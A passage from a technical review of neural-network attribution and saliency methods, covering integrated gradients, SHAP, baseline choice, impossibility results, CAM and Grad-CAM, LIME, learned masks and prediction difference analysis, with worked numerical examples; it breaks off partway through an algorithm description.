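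Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only methods that integrate gradients along a path satisfy the dummy, linearity, completeness and implementation invariance axioms together. They also argued that the straight line is the only single path that preserves symmetry as well. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims. They give four new sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients within a class of baseline methods. One set replaces symmetry with a stronger condition called symmetric monotonicity.

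The best evidence that the method is useful is a fault it uncovered in a network that predicted whether a molecule would be active against a biological target. The method gave several atoms identical relevances although they were bonded to different neighbours. Sundararajan and colleagues found that the network could not tell these atoms apart because its architecture did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs. They confirmed the fault in the architecture itself, without relying on whether the map looked plausible.

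### SHAP and its regression

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, also started from axioms but arrived at the Shapley value, the average of what a feature adds over all orders of becoming known. They noticed that LRP, DeepLIFT and several other methods all approximate the model by a sum,

$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing. They then set three conditions. The sum must equal the model's output when all the features are present, a missing feature must get zero, and if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every group of other features as before, its relevance must not fall. Only the Shapley value satisfies all three. Lundberg and Lee called the result SHAP, for "Shapley additive explanations".

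Their main practical contribution was to estimate all the Shapley values together by regression. Kernel SHAP switches random groups of features on and off, records the model's output for each group, and fits the sum $g$ by weighted least squares. A group of $s$ features out of $M$ gets the weight

$$\pi(s) = \frac{M - 1}{\binom{M}{s}\, s\,(M - s)}$$

With ten features, a group of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, while a group of five has a weight of about 0.0014. The smallest and largest groups get more weight because adding a feature to a nearly empty group, or removing one from a nearly full group, reveals the most about that feature alone. The empty and full groups have infinite weight, which forces the sum to match the model's output exactly in those two cases.

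For $\min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$, the empty group gives 0 and the full group gives 1, so $\phi_0 = 0$ and $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 1$. Either feature alone also gives 1. The regression minimises $(1 - \phi_1)^2 + (1 - \phi_2)^2$ under that constraint, so both relevances are 1/2. When Lundberg and Lee tested Kernel SHAP on decision trees, it needed fewer runs of the model than sampling each Shapley value separately. They also proposed Deep SHAP for deep networks, which passes Shapley values for small components of the network backwards with DeepLIFT's multipliers.

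They supported the choice of axioms with two small user studies. In one, 52 people read about three men who answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together won a dollar for each correct answer in the best score. The participants' divisions of the 5 dollars were much closer to the Shapley value, which gives 3, 2 and 0, than to the other methods. In the other study, 30 people divided a sickness score between two symptoms, with a similar result. The studies suggest that people find the Shapley value fair for dividing a prize, the problem it was designed for, but they are weak evidence that it is the right measure of what a network used.

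### Where the methods agree

Every method that satisfies completeness and treats the inputs alike gives each input of $\min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$ a score of 1/2 at (1, 1). Raising $x_2$ to 3 leaves the output at 1 but removes the symmetry, and the methods no longer all agree.

| Method | Relevances at (1, 1) | Relevances at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| LRP, basic rule | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
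| Removing one feature | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4, 3/4 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4, 3/4 |
| Shapley value | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Integrated gradients divides the output in proportion to the size of the inputs. The Shapley value divides it equally, because either input alone is enough to produce it. Each method is provably the only one that satisfies its own set of axioms, so the proofs cannot settle which method is right without agreement on the axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case and call the preference between the methods "somewhat subjective".

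Ancona and colleagues worked out when some of the methods must agree. They showed that three of them use the same backward pass and differ only in what they multiply by at a nonlinear unit $f$ with input $z$:

| Method | Factor at the unit |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | $f'(z)$ |
| LRP, epsilon rule with a very small $\varepsilon$ | $f(z)/z$ |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | $\bigl(f(z) - f(\bar{z})\bigr)/(z - \bar{z})$ |

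For a ReLU, $f(z)/z$ is 1 when the input is positive and 0 when it is negative, as is the derivative, so the first two methods are identical in ReLU networks. If the network has no biases and the baseline is zero, $\bar{z}$ is zero in every unit and DeepLIFT gives the same result. Integrated gradients does too, because scaling the input of such a network only scales its activations and leaves the gradient unchanged along the path. The differences between these methods in ReLU networks therefore come from the biases. In the running example, the hidden unit's bias of 1 makes the output level off.

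The epsilon rule breaks down with a sigmoid because a sigmoid outputs 0.5 for an input of 0. At an input of $z = 0.01$, the ratio $f(z)/z$ is about 50, and a few features can receive nearly all the relevance.

To compare the methods in trained networks, Ancona and colleagues removed random groups of features and measured how well the sum of their relevances predicted the change in the output. They used 100 groups of each size for about 1,000 inputs per data set, with networks for digits, photographs and film reviews. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT behaved very similarly in most networks, so DeepLIFT can serve as a faster substitute. The exception was an LSTM, a network for sequences in which units multiply each other's outputs. In such a network, DeepLIFT's relevances no longer add up to the change in the output. On a shallow network for film reviews, all the methods gave nearly the same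 results because the network was almost linear.

The methods can agree with each other and still misrepresent the data. Haufe and colleagues list LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, integrated gradients and SHAP among the methods that assign relevance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target.

### The choice of baseline

The main objection to these methods concerns the baseline. In integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, each relevance contains the factor $x_i - \bar{x}_i$. If the baseline is a black image, this factor is zero for every black pixel, so those pixels get no relevance however much the network relies on them. For a photograph of a black cat on a white sofa, the map could highlight only the sofa and the cat's eyes.

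For example, suppose the input is a single pixel whose brightness $x$ runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the score $1 - x$ measures darkness. A black pixel scores 1.

| Baseline | Score of the baseline | Relevance of the black pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | 0 |
| Grey | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White | 0 | 1 |

All three results satisfy completeness. They correctly answer different questions, since the difference between a black pixel and a black baseline really is nothing.

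Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has a score near zero, and they think a black image meets both conditions in object recognition. They concede that an image of random noise would also work, and prefer black partly because it may show edges more cleanly. Ancona and colleagues consider zero a reasonable but arbitrary choice, because zero can occur in real images.

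A baseline of zero means different things in different networks. Shrikumar and colleagues used zero for handwritten digits because it was the background colour. Ancona and colleagues scaled the same digits from −1 for the background to 1 for the strokes, so zero was mid-grey and the background could get relevance because it differed from the baseline. In one of their networks, integrated gradients put high relevance on the empty middle of a handwritten zero. That may be sensible, since a stroke there would have made it a different digit, but a black baseline would have ruled it out. Later tests also found that adding a constant to every pixel can change some of these maps even when the network compensates for it.

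One remedy is to choose a baseline that suits the task. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking what the user wants to measure differences against. For DNA, they used the average frequency of each letter or shuffled versions of the sequence itself.

Another remedy is to average over many baselines, such as images drawn from the training data. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes two methods that do this. Expected gradients extends integrated gradients, and DeepSHAP extends DeepLIFT. The relevances add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baselines. In the example with one pixel, if all levels of brightness are equally likely, the average score is 0.5 and the black pixel gets 0.5. Black is no longer special, but someone still has to choose the set of baselines, and a pixel of average brightness can now get little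 relevance for the same reason a black one did before.

### What a complete method cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) raised a more general objection. People often use relevances to predict what would happen if a feature changed. They may read a positive relevance as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output, or a relevance near zero as a sign that the feature has no effect. The paper cites a study of clinical trials that used near-zero Shapley values to identify entry criteria with no effect on the measured benefit of a treatment.

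Three models with a single feature show why this can go wrong. Each model outputs 0 at the baseline, $x = 0$, and 1 at the input, $x = 1$. The first model's output rises steadily. The second's rises to 2 at $x = 0.5$ and then falls. The third's reaches 1 at $x = 0.5$ and stays flat. Completeness requires the relevance to be 1 in all three cases, but a slight increase in the feature would raise the first output, lower the second and leave the third unchanged.

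The theorem extends this to many features. It covers any method that is complete and linear, where linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's relevance depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify. The theorem has two main conditions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline puts some weight outside the small neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
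2. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

Under these conditions, fixing a model's behaviour near the input still allows a feature's relevance to be any number. The proof uses models that depend on only one feature. Linearity reduces the problem to that feature, and completeness makes its relevance equal to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline. Changing the model's behaviour far from the input can shift this difference to any value.

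Suppose someone uses the relevance to decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. Sensitivity here means the guaranteed probability of recognising the second behaviour, and specificity that of recognising the first. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss scores 0.5 for both, so no rule that uses only the relevance can guarantee a better score. The plain gradient does answer the question correctly for small enough changes.

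The theorem does not show that these methods fail at what they were designed to do. In the running example, a relevance of 1/2 correctly describes a share of the rise from 0 to 1, even though increasing $x_1$ further would do nothing. The result also depends on how rich the class of models is. For a linear model, the relevance and the baseline are enough to recover the weight, unless the feature equals its baseline value. The guarantee also covers the worst case over every model in the class, whereas training might produce only well-behaved ones. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledged and tested this last possibility.

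They trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of small images. For 20 examples per network, they varied single features by up to 10% of their range and recorded whether the output rose or fell and whether it was sensitive to the change. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, a method that fits a simple model around the input, did much better on some tables. On images, every method did about as well as guessing, which suggests that the image results have less to do with completeness than with the difficulty of predicting the effect of a single pixel, and few people read a heat map one pixel at a time.

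They advise stating the question precisely, then testing it by running the model on changed inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs can detect dependence on a ten-pixel watermark with over 90% probability and no false alarms, provided that the output cannot change faster than the input. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this test does not replace a map of a whole photograph, but it could be used to check a suspicion based on one.

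### Equally good models

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, meaning that one nearly determines another, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. "Complete" has a different sense here: the ranking must put one feature of every pair above the other. The proof is four lines long and has been verified in Lean, a proof-checking language.

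The argument assumes only that equally good models can use different features. Suppose two columns of a table are identical, and two trained models make the same predictions, one using only the first column and the other using only the second. A faithful ranking puts the column each model uses on top, but a stable ranking must be the same for both models. These requirements conflict unless the ranking leaves the two columns tied. The paper also shows that there are exactly two families of ways to trade off the three properties, one of which combines an ensemble of models.

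This is less of a problem for someone who wants to explain one fixed network, because the ranking can be faithful to that network even if it differs for others. It matters more to a scientist who uses the map to study correlated genes, because a retrained network could rank a different gene first with no loss of accuracy.

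## 2015 to 2017: class activation maps, local linear models and learned masks

Between 2015 and 2017, several groups explained a network's decisions by region rather than by pixel. Some used the network's last convolutional layer, which keeps a rough layout of the photograph. Others hid parts of the photograph, as Zeiler and Fergus had done with their grey square, but chose the parts more flexibly.

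### Class activation mapping

In the last convolutional layer, a value in the top left corner of a feature map comes from roughly the top left of the photograph. AlexNet and similar networks lose this layout in their fully connected layers, where every unit combines all positions. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, took those layers out. They put in global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its average, and a single layer of weights that turns the averages into class scores. If $A_{ij}^k$ is the activation of feature map $k$ at position $(i, j)$, $Z$ is the number of positions and $w_k^c$ is the map's weight for class $c$, the class score is

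$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c\, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \Bigl( \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k \Bigr)$$

The expression in brackets, one number per position, is the class activation map (CAM). Its average is the class score, so the method satisfies completeness for positions in the last layer, but not for pixels. Software then enlarges the map to the size of the photograph. This step is only approximate because a cell of a 14 by 14 map lies over 16 by 16 pixels, but its activation depends on a much larger area.

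The method works only for networks with this design, so Zhou and colleagues had to modify and retrain the standard networks. The classification error usually rose by one or two percentage points. AlexNet's single-guess error rose the most, from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%.

To locate objects, Zhou and colleagues drew a box around the largest connected region in which the map exceeded 20% of its maximum. With GoogLeNet, this gave a top-5 localisation error of 42.9% on ImageNet, compared with 46.4% for the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues. A better rule for choosing the five boxes reduced the error to 37.1%. Zhou and colleagues call this surprisingly close to the 34.2% of an AlexNet trained with boxes. However, GoogLeNet is deeper than AlexNet, so the fairer comparison is with a GoogLeNet trained with boxes, which reached 26.7%.

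### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to retrain. Their method takes the weight of each feature map from the gradient of the class score, averaged over all positions:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \Bigr)$$

If the network ends in global average pooling, the gradient is $w_k^c / Z$ at every position, so the weights match those of CAM up to a constant. For other convolutional networks, one forward pass and part of a backward pass are enough to compute the map.

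For example, suppose the last layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, with average gradients of 0.5 and −1:

$$0.5 \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} - 1 \begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&-3\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The ReLU in the last step turns the −3 into 0, even though it was the largest value in the array by magnitude and was evidence against the class. In the finished map, the top right corner therefore looks the same as the bottom left, where both feature maps were inactive.

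Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because negative values often belong to other objects in the photograph. Without it, the single-guess localisation error in one of their tests rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. The ReLU is therefore useful for finding the cat, but not for learning why the network was unsure about it. To explain the network's doubt, they suggest reversing the sign of the gradients, which in the example gives a map with 3 in the top right corner and 0 elsewhere. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, such a map for "cat" would ideally highlight the dog.

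In the main localisation test, they used VGG-16, a network with 16 layers of weights:

| Method | Retrained | Localisation error, one guess | Localisation error, five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | No | 61.12% | 51.46% |
| CAM | Yes | 57.20% | 45.14% |
| Grad-CAM | No | 56.51% | 46.41% |

Grad-CAM beat the gradient map under both measures, but CAM beat Grad-CAM with five guesses, even though retraining had made CAM's network a worse classifier. Grad-CAM's main advantage over CAM is therefore that it works on existing networks without retraining.

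The map is still coarse, with 14 by 14 cells on VGG-16. When Selvaraju and colleagues used such maps to train a network to outline objects, the network missed the thin frames of bicycles. In another photograph it outlined two people's faces but not their clothes, possibly because the faces mattered most for the label.

To add detail, they multiplied the enlarged map pixel by pixel by the guided backpropagation map and called the result guided Grad-CAM. In one study, 43 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw maps for photographs with two kinds of object and had to name the object each map was meant to explain. They were right for 61.23% of the guided Grad-CAM maps and 44.44% of the guided backpropagation maps. Guessing would be right half the time, so guided backpropagation alone did not help, and adding Grad-CAM helped moderately.

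In the other study, 54 workers compared a map from VGG-16 with one from the less accurate AlexNet, for photographs that both networks had labelled correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, with positive numbers favouring VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that the maps help people trust the better network. But workers showed most of this preference with guided backpropagation alone, and they may just have preferred the network with the tidier pictures. A harder test would include a poor network with tidy maps.

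They also compared the maps with occlusion maps over 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Even Grad-CAM's correlation is low, given that it and occlusion are supposed to find the same important regions.

The most convincing result for Grad-CAM is that the researchers used it to find and repair a fault in a classifier. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses on 250 search-engine images of each, and it classified 82% of the test images correctly. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hair. The researchers then counted the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, accuracy rose to 90%. They used the map only to decide what to check, and confirmed the fault by counting the images and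 retraining the network.

### LIME

Grad-CAM needs access to the network's activations and gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method that needs only its outputs. LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. For a photograph, it works as follows:

1. Divide the photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
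2. Make many copies of the photograph, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out.
3. Run the network on every copy and record the probability of the class.
4. Weight each copy by its similarity to the original, using $\pi(z) = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between them.
5. Fit a linear model $g$ that predicts the probability $f$ from which superpixels are visible, minimising $\sum_z \pi(z)\,(f(z) - g(z))^2$ with at most $K$ nonzero coefficients.

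The coefficients are the relevances. To choose the $K$ superpixels, Ribeiro and colleagues use the lasso, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to zero. They use $K = 10$ in their examples with photographs. Alber gives code for LIME that uses 1,000 copies and replaces the lasso with ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients but keeps every superpixel. Kernel SHAP fits the same kind of model as LIME with different weights.

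The distance weights can change the result considerably. In a photograph with two superpixels, either of which is enough for the label, the output is 1 unless both are hidden. If all four combinations get the same weight, the best linear fit with a constant term gives each superpixel a relevance of 0.5. If the original instead gets a weight of 1, each copy with one superpixel hidden 0.5, and the copy with both hidden 0.1, the relevances fall to 0.2. As the weighting narrows further around the original, they approach 0, which is also the result of hiding one superpixel at a time. The width $\sigma$ therefore determines how well LIME handles saturation, and there is no theoretical rule for choosing it.

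Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on book and DVD reviews, using simple classifiers trained to use at most ten words of any review, so the correct answers were known. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. A method that removed words one by one did much worse on decision trees, because removing a single word often did not change the prediction.

LIME's best-known experiment uses a deliberately bad classifier, trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. Ten of its predictions were shown to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, but the classifier labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students answered questions about the classifier before and after seeing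 LIME's explanations for the same photographs.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large and in the right direction. However, there was no control group that looked at the photographs a second time without the maps, and snow is an easy cue to recognise once a map highlights it. A network that relied on the texture of the fur would be harder to detect, because the highlighted superpixels would lie on the animal, as they would for a network that recognised it properly. Ribeiro and colleagues give the related example of a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", which no selection of superpixels can explain because the colour is everywhere.

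Another problem is that the copies are random, so two runs on the same photograph can give different maps. Ribeiro and colleagues thought LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise". *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting it involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. A rough calculation shows how much sampling alone can matter. Fifty superpixels have about $10^{15}$ combinations, of which LIME might try 1,000. Suppose the copies all have equal weight, each hides about half of the superpixels, and the network's output scatters around the linear model with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of each coefficient is then

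$$\frac{2 \times 0.2}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.013$$

Two superpixels with true coefficients of 0.03 and 0.02 would be ranked in the wrong order in more than a quarter of runs. Using 10,000 copies would reduce this to about 4% but take ten times the computation. Fixing the random seed would make the map repeatable but no more accurate.

More copies cannot help if a linear model fits the network badly. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that users can measure how well the model fits on the same copies. Without that measurement, someone viewing the map has to assume that the fit was good.

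### Learned masks

LIME can only hide whole superpixels, whose borders it fixes in advance. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, let an optimiser choose the region. A mask $m$ gives every pixel a value between 1, which keeps it, and 0, which replaces it with a constant colour, noise or a strong blur. If $\Phi(x, m)$ is the altered photograph, the deletion version looks for the smallest region whose removal destroys the class probability $f_c$:

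$$\min_m \; \lambda \sum_u (1 - m_u) + f_c(\Phi(x, m))$$

The preservation version looks for the smallest region that is enough to keep the probability high, by minimising $\lambda \sum_u m_u - f_c(\Phi(x, m))$. The two can give different answers for the same decision. For the photograph with two sufficient superpixels and $\lambda = 0.1$, the objectives are:

| Superpixels hidden | Deletion objective | Preservation objective |
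|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| One | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0 |

Deletion hides both superpixels, so it handles saturation correctly. Preservation keeps only one, and nothing in the objective determines which. Deletion still depends on the starting mask. Fong and Vedaldi adjust the mask by gradient descent, which would make no progress from the intact photograph because hiding a little of either superpixel adds to the penalty without lowering the probability. They start instead from a blurred circle in the centre, just large enough to achieve 99% of the effect of blurring the whole image.

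An optimiser with this much freedom can also find a mask that creates an adversarial pattern, in which small, carefully placed changes make a network misclassify a photograph that looks the same to a person. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask created swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it left a pole in place and added sharp marks to the sky. These masks lowered the probability as intended, but they did not show what the network normally relies on.

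Fong and Vedaldi therefore made intricate masks expensive:

$$\min_m \; \lambda_1 \sum_u (1 - m_u) + \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m_u \rVert_3^3 + \mathbb{E}_\tau\bigl[f_c(\Phi(x_\tau, m))\bigr]$$

The second term penalises differences between neighbouring mask values. In one dimension, the masks 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 both hide three pixels, but the first has five jumps and the second has one. The last term averages over copies $x_\tau$ of the photograph shifted by a few pixels, so a pattern that works only in one exact position gains little. The mask has 28 by 28 values, and the method enlarges and blurs it. The search takes 300 steps.

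To check that the masks marked real regions, they simplified them to plain shapes and applied them to 5,000 photographs. The probability fell quickly whether they filled the shapes with blur, noise or a constant colour, although they had optimised the masks for blur alone. This is good evidence that the masks were not adversarial patterns, which would probably stop working after such changes.

A learned mask is also easy to test directly, because it describes an edit to the photograph. In a photograph of a plate of chocolate sauce, the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Hiding the spoon by hand lowered the probability of "chocolate sauce" more than hiding the jar, and the training images for the class seemed to contain more spoons than jars. In a photograph of a truck, another attribution method had highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the probability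 of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

### A network that draws the mask

Searching for a new mask for every photograph is slow. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, trained a second network to produce the mask in one pass, at more than 100 photographs per second. It learned from 250,000 photographs by minimising

$$-\log p_{\text{in}} + \lambda_1\, p_{\text{out}}^{\lambda_2} + \lambda_3 T + \lambda_4 A$$

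Here $p_{\text{in}}$ is the class probability when only the highlighted region is visible, and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the probability when only the rest is visible. These two terms combine preservation (the classifier should recognise the object from the region alone) and deletion (it should fail to recognise the object from the rest). $T$ sums the squared differences between neighbouring mask values, which keeps the mask smooth, and $A$ is the mask's average value, which keeps the region small.

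At first the mask network ignored the requested class and always outlined the most prominent object. Dabkowski and Gal therefore requested a wrong class 30% of the time during training and applied only the area penalty in those cases, so that the best output was an empty mask. They also filled the hidden parts with either a blurred version of the photograph or a noisy colour, chosen at random, which made it harder for the network to exploit one kind of filling.

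They compared methods by how often a box around the highlighted region failed to match the object, using GoogLeNet and giving every method the correct label:

| Method | Localisation error |
|---|---|
| Trained mask network | 36.9% |
| Gradient map | 41.7% |
| Masks optimised one at a time | 43.1% |
| Fixed box in the centre of the image | 46.3% |
| CAM | 48.1% |

The fixed box is the same for every photograph and still beat CAM, so scores on this test are weak evidence of how well a method explains the classifier's decisions. A sharp outline may also reflect what the mask network has learned about objects rather than what the classifier used. The mask network's first layers came from a network already trained on ImageNet, and it can draw a mask without running the classifier. Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that their mask network may have its own biases. They also got clear masks from a mask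 network trained from scratch on small images, so pretraining can't be the only source of the outlines, but the mask network itself still could be. Running the classifier on the masked photograph would be a useful check, and it takes only one more pass.

### Extensions up to 2026

*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) describes Opti-CAM, a 2024 method that searches for the feature-map weights that maximise the class score of the masked photograph. The result is in effect a learned mask built from a class activation map. Kernel SHAP still uses LIME's weighted regression, and researchers still use Grad-CAM as the starting point for new variants.

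Many of these variants are designed to recover the information Grad-CAM loses by averaging the gradient. In the earlier example, the first feature map had activations of 1 in the top left and 2 in the bottom right, and an average gradient of 0.5. Suppose the gradient was 2 in the top left and 0 everywhere else. Grad-CAM still puts its peak in the bottom right, where a small change in the activation would not affect the score. HiResCAM, a variant from 2020, multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which gives 2 in the top left and 0 in the bottom right.

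SVD-Fusion CAM arranges the gradients in a table with one row per position and one column per feature map, and keeps only its one to three strongest patterns. It then combines the resulting map with one from an earlier layer, which has smaller cells. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared it with eight other methods on 859 brain scans with tumours and 1,401 everyday photographs. In the table below, "peak" is the share of images in which the map's highest point lay inside the tumour or object. "Lift" is the share of the map's total inside that area, divided by the share of the image that the area covers, so a uniform map scores 1.

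| Method | Scans, peak | Scans, median lift | Photographs, peak | Photographs, median lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 19.9% | 1.65 | 89.0% | 1.53 |
| HiResCAM | 25.4% | 2.02 | 91.4% | 1.63 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, last layer only | 25.8% | 2.19 | 91.2% | 1.72 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 43.3% | 2.31 | 94.7% | 1.71 |

Most of the improvement in the peak came from adding the earlier layer, while the other methods used only the last one. Pituitary tumours fill on average less than one cell of the last layer's 8 by 8 grid, and Grad-CAM's peak fell inside them in only 1.3% of scans. SVD-Fusion CAM reached 27.7% with a 30 by 30 grid added. However, adding the finer grid to a variant with a single weight per feature map made the results on the scans slightly worse. The extra computation was about 3% of Grad-CAM's running time.

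A map that locates the tumour more accurately does not necessarily explain the classifier's decision better. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues deleted or restored pixels in the order given by each map, their method had no reliable advantage over HiResCAM. They also found much lower lift for gliomas, which spread into the surrounding tissue, than for meningiomas, which have sharp borders, although the two kinds of tumour fill a similar number of cells. The classifier may be using swelling around the glioma, outside the area the annotators marked. If so, a faithful map would highlight the swelling and get a lower localisation score as a result.

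## 2016 to 2017: prediction difference analysis for deep networks

Replacing part of a photograph with a grey square, blur or noise adds something new to the image, so the network responds to the replacement as well as to the loss of what was there. The 2008 method for tabular data instead averaged the prediction over many possible values of the missing feature. Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016) applied this idea to photographs in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, and presented a short version at a workshop the same year. The revised 2017 paper, with Tameem Adel as a fourth author, added a study of brain scans and the name "prediction difference analysis".

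The 2008 method has two drawbacks for photographs. It draws the missing value without regard to the rest of the input, so it might put a red pixel in the middle of a clear blue sky. It also removes one feature at a time, and removing one pixel out of 50,176 should hardly change a network's output. Zintgraf and colleagues instead removed a square window of pixels and filled it with values that are likely given the pixels around it. They also extended the analysis from the network's output to its hidden units.

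### Filling a window from its surroundings

Ideally, the method would sample the window's contents given every other pixel in the photograph, which would require a model of whole photographs. Zintgraf and colleagues made two simplifying assumptions. A pixel depends mostly on the pixels near it, and this dependence is the same everywhere in the image. They therefore placed each window $\mathbf{x}_w$ of $k \times k$ pixels inside a larger patch $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_w$ of $l \times l$ pixels and used only the rest of that patch to predict it:

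$$p(\mathbf{x}_w \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus w}) \approx p(\mathbf{x}_w \mid \hat{\mathbf{x}}_w \setminus \mathbf{x}_w)$$

For photographs they usually set $k = 10$ and $l = 14$, so a border two pixels wide predicts the 100 pixels inside it.

The model of the patch is a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution, which needs only the average value of each pixel and the covariance of every pair. In 2016 the researchers estimated these from about 25,000 ImageNet patches. If the subscript 1 stands for the window and 2 for the border, the mean and covariance of the whole patch are

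$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix}\mu_1\\ \mu_2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}\Sigma_{11} & \Sigma_{12}\\ \Sigma_{21} & \Sigma_{22}\end{pmatrix}$$

Once the border has the values $\mathbf{x}_2$, the window again follows a normal distribution, with the mean and covariance

$$\mu_{1|2} = \mu_1 + \Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{22}^{-1}(\mathbf{x}_2 - \mu_2), \qquad \Sigma_{1|2} = \Sigma_{11} - \Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{22}^{-1}\Sigma_{21}$$

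The first formula shifts the average window according to how far the border differs from the average border. The second gives the remaining uncertainty about the window.

For example, suppose pixel values average 120 with a standard deviation of 60, and neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.95. If the only known pixel is a neighbour with a value of 200, the missing pixel has an expected value of 120 + 0.95 × 80 = 196 and a standard deviation of 19. In the middle of a window, the nearest known pixel is five pixels away. If that pixel is also 200 and the correlation over that distance is 0.77, the expected value is 182 and the standard deviation is 38. The samples therefore match the photograph closely at the edge of the window and vary much more in the middle.

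Zintgraf's published code, *DeepVis PredDiff* (2016), draws a sample by finding a matrix $A$ for which $AA^\top = \Sigma_{1|2}$, multiplying it by a vector $\mathbf{z}$ of independent random numbers, and adding the mean to get $\mu_{1|2} + A\mathbf{z}$. It then clips values to the range found in the data. The code fits a separate Gaussian to each colour channel. In a photograph of a grey wall, the red, green and blue values rise and fall together, but in these samples they vary independently around the predicted grey, which produces coloured specks.

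A more basic limitation is that $\Sigma_{1|2}$ does not depend on $\mathbf{x}_2$, so the samples vary as much in a smooth sky as in a hedge. A window in the sky gets the right colour but a texture that skies do not have, so the filling still adds something to the photograph, though far less than a grey square does. Zhou and Kainz also object that a Gaussian is a poor model of natural images and that a small patch carries no information about the rest of the scene (*Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results*, 2018).

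Sarpong and Commey explain that conditional sampling keeps the altered inputs closer to real ones than filling in fixed values does, but requires a model of how the features vary together.

### The algorithm line by line

The algorithm takes a network, a photograph $\mathbf{x}$ of $n \times n$ pixels, a class $c$, the sizes $k$ and $l$, a patch model, and the number of samples $S$. It proceeds as follows:

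1. Create two arrays of zeros the size of the photograph. "WE" will hold the sum of the weights of evidence for each pixel, and "counts" the number of windows that have included it.
2. Select a window $\mathbf{x}_w$, make a copy $\mathbf{x}'$ of the photograph, and set a running sum to zero.
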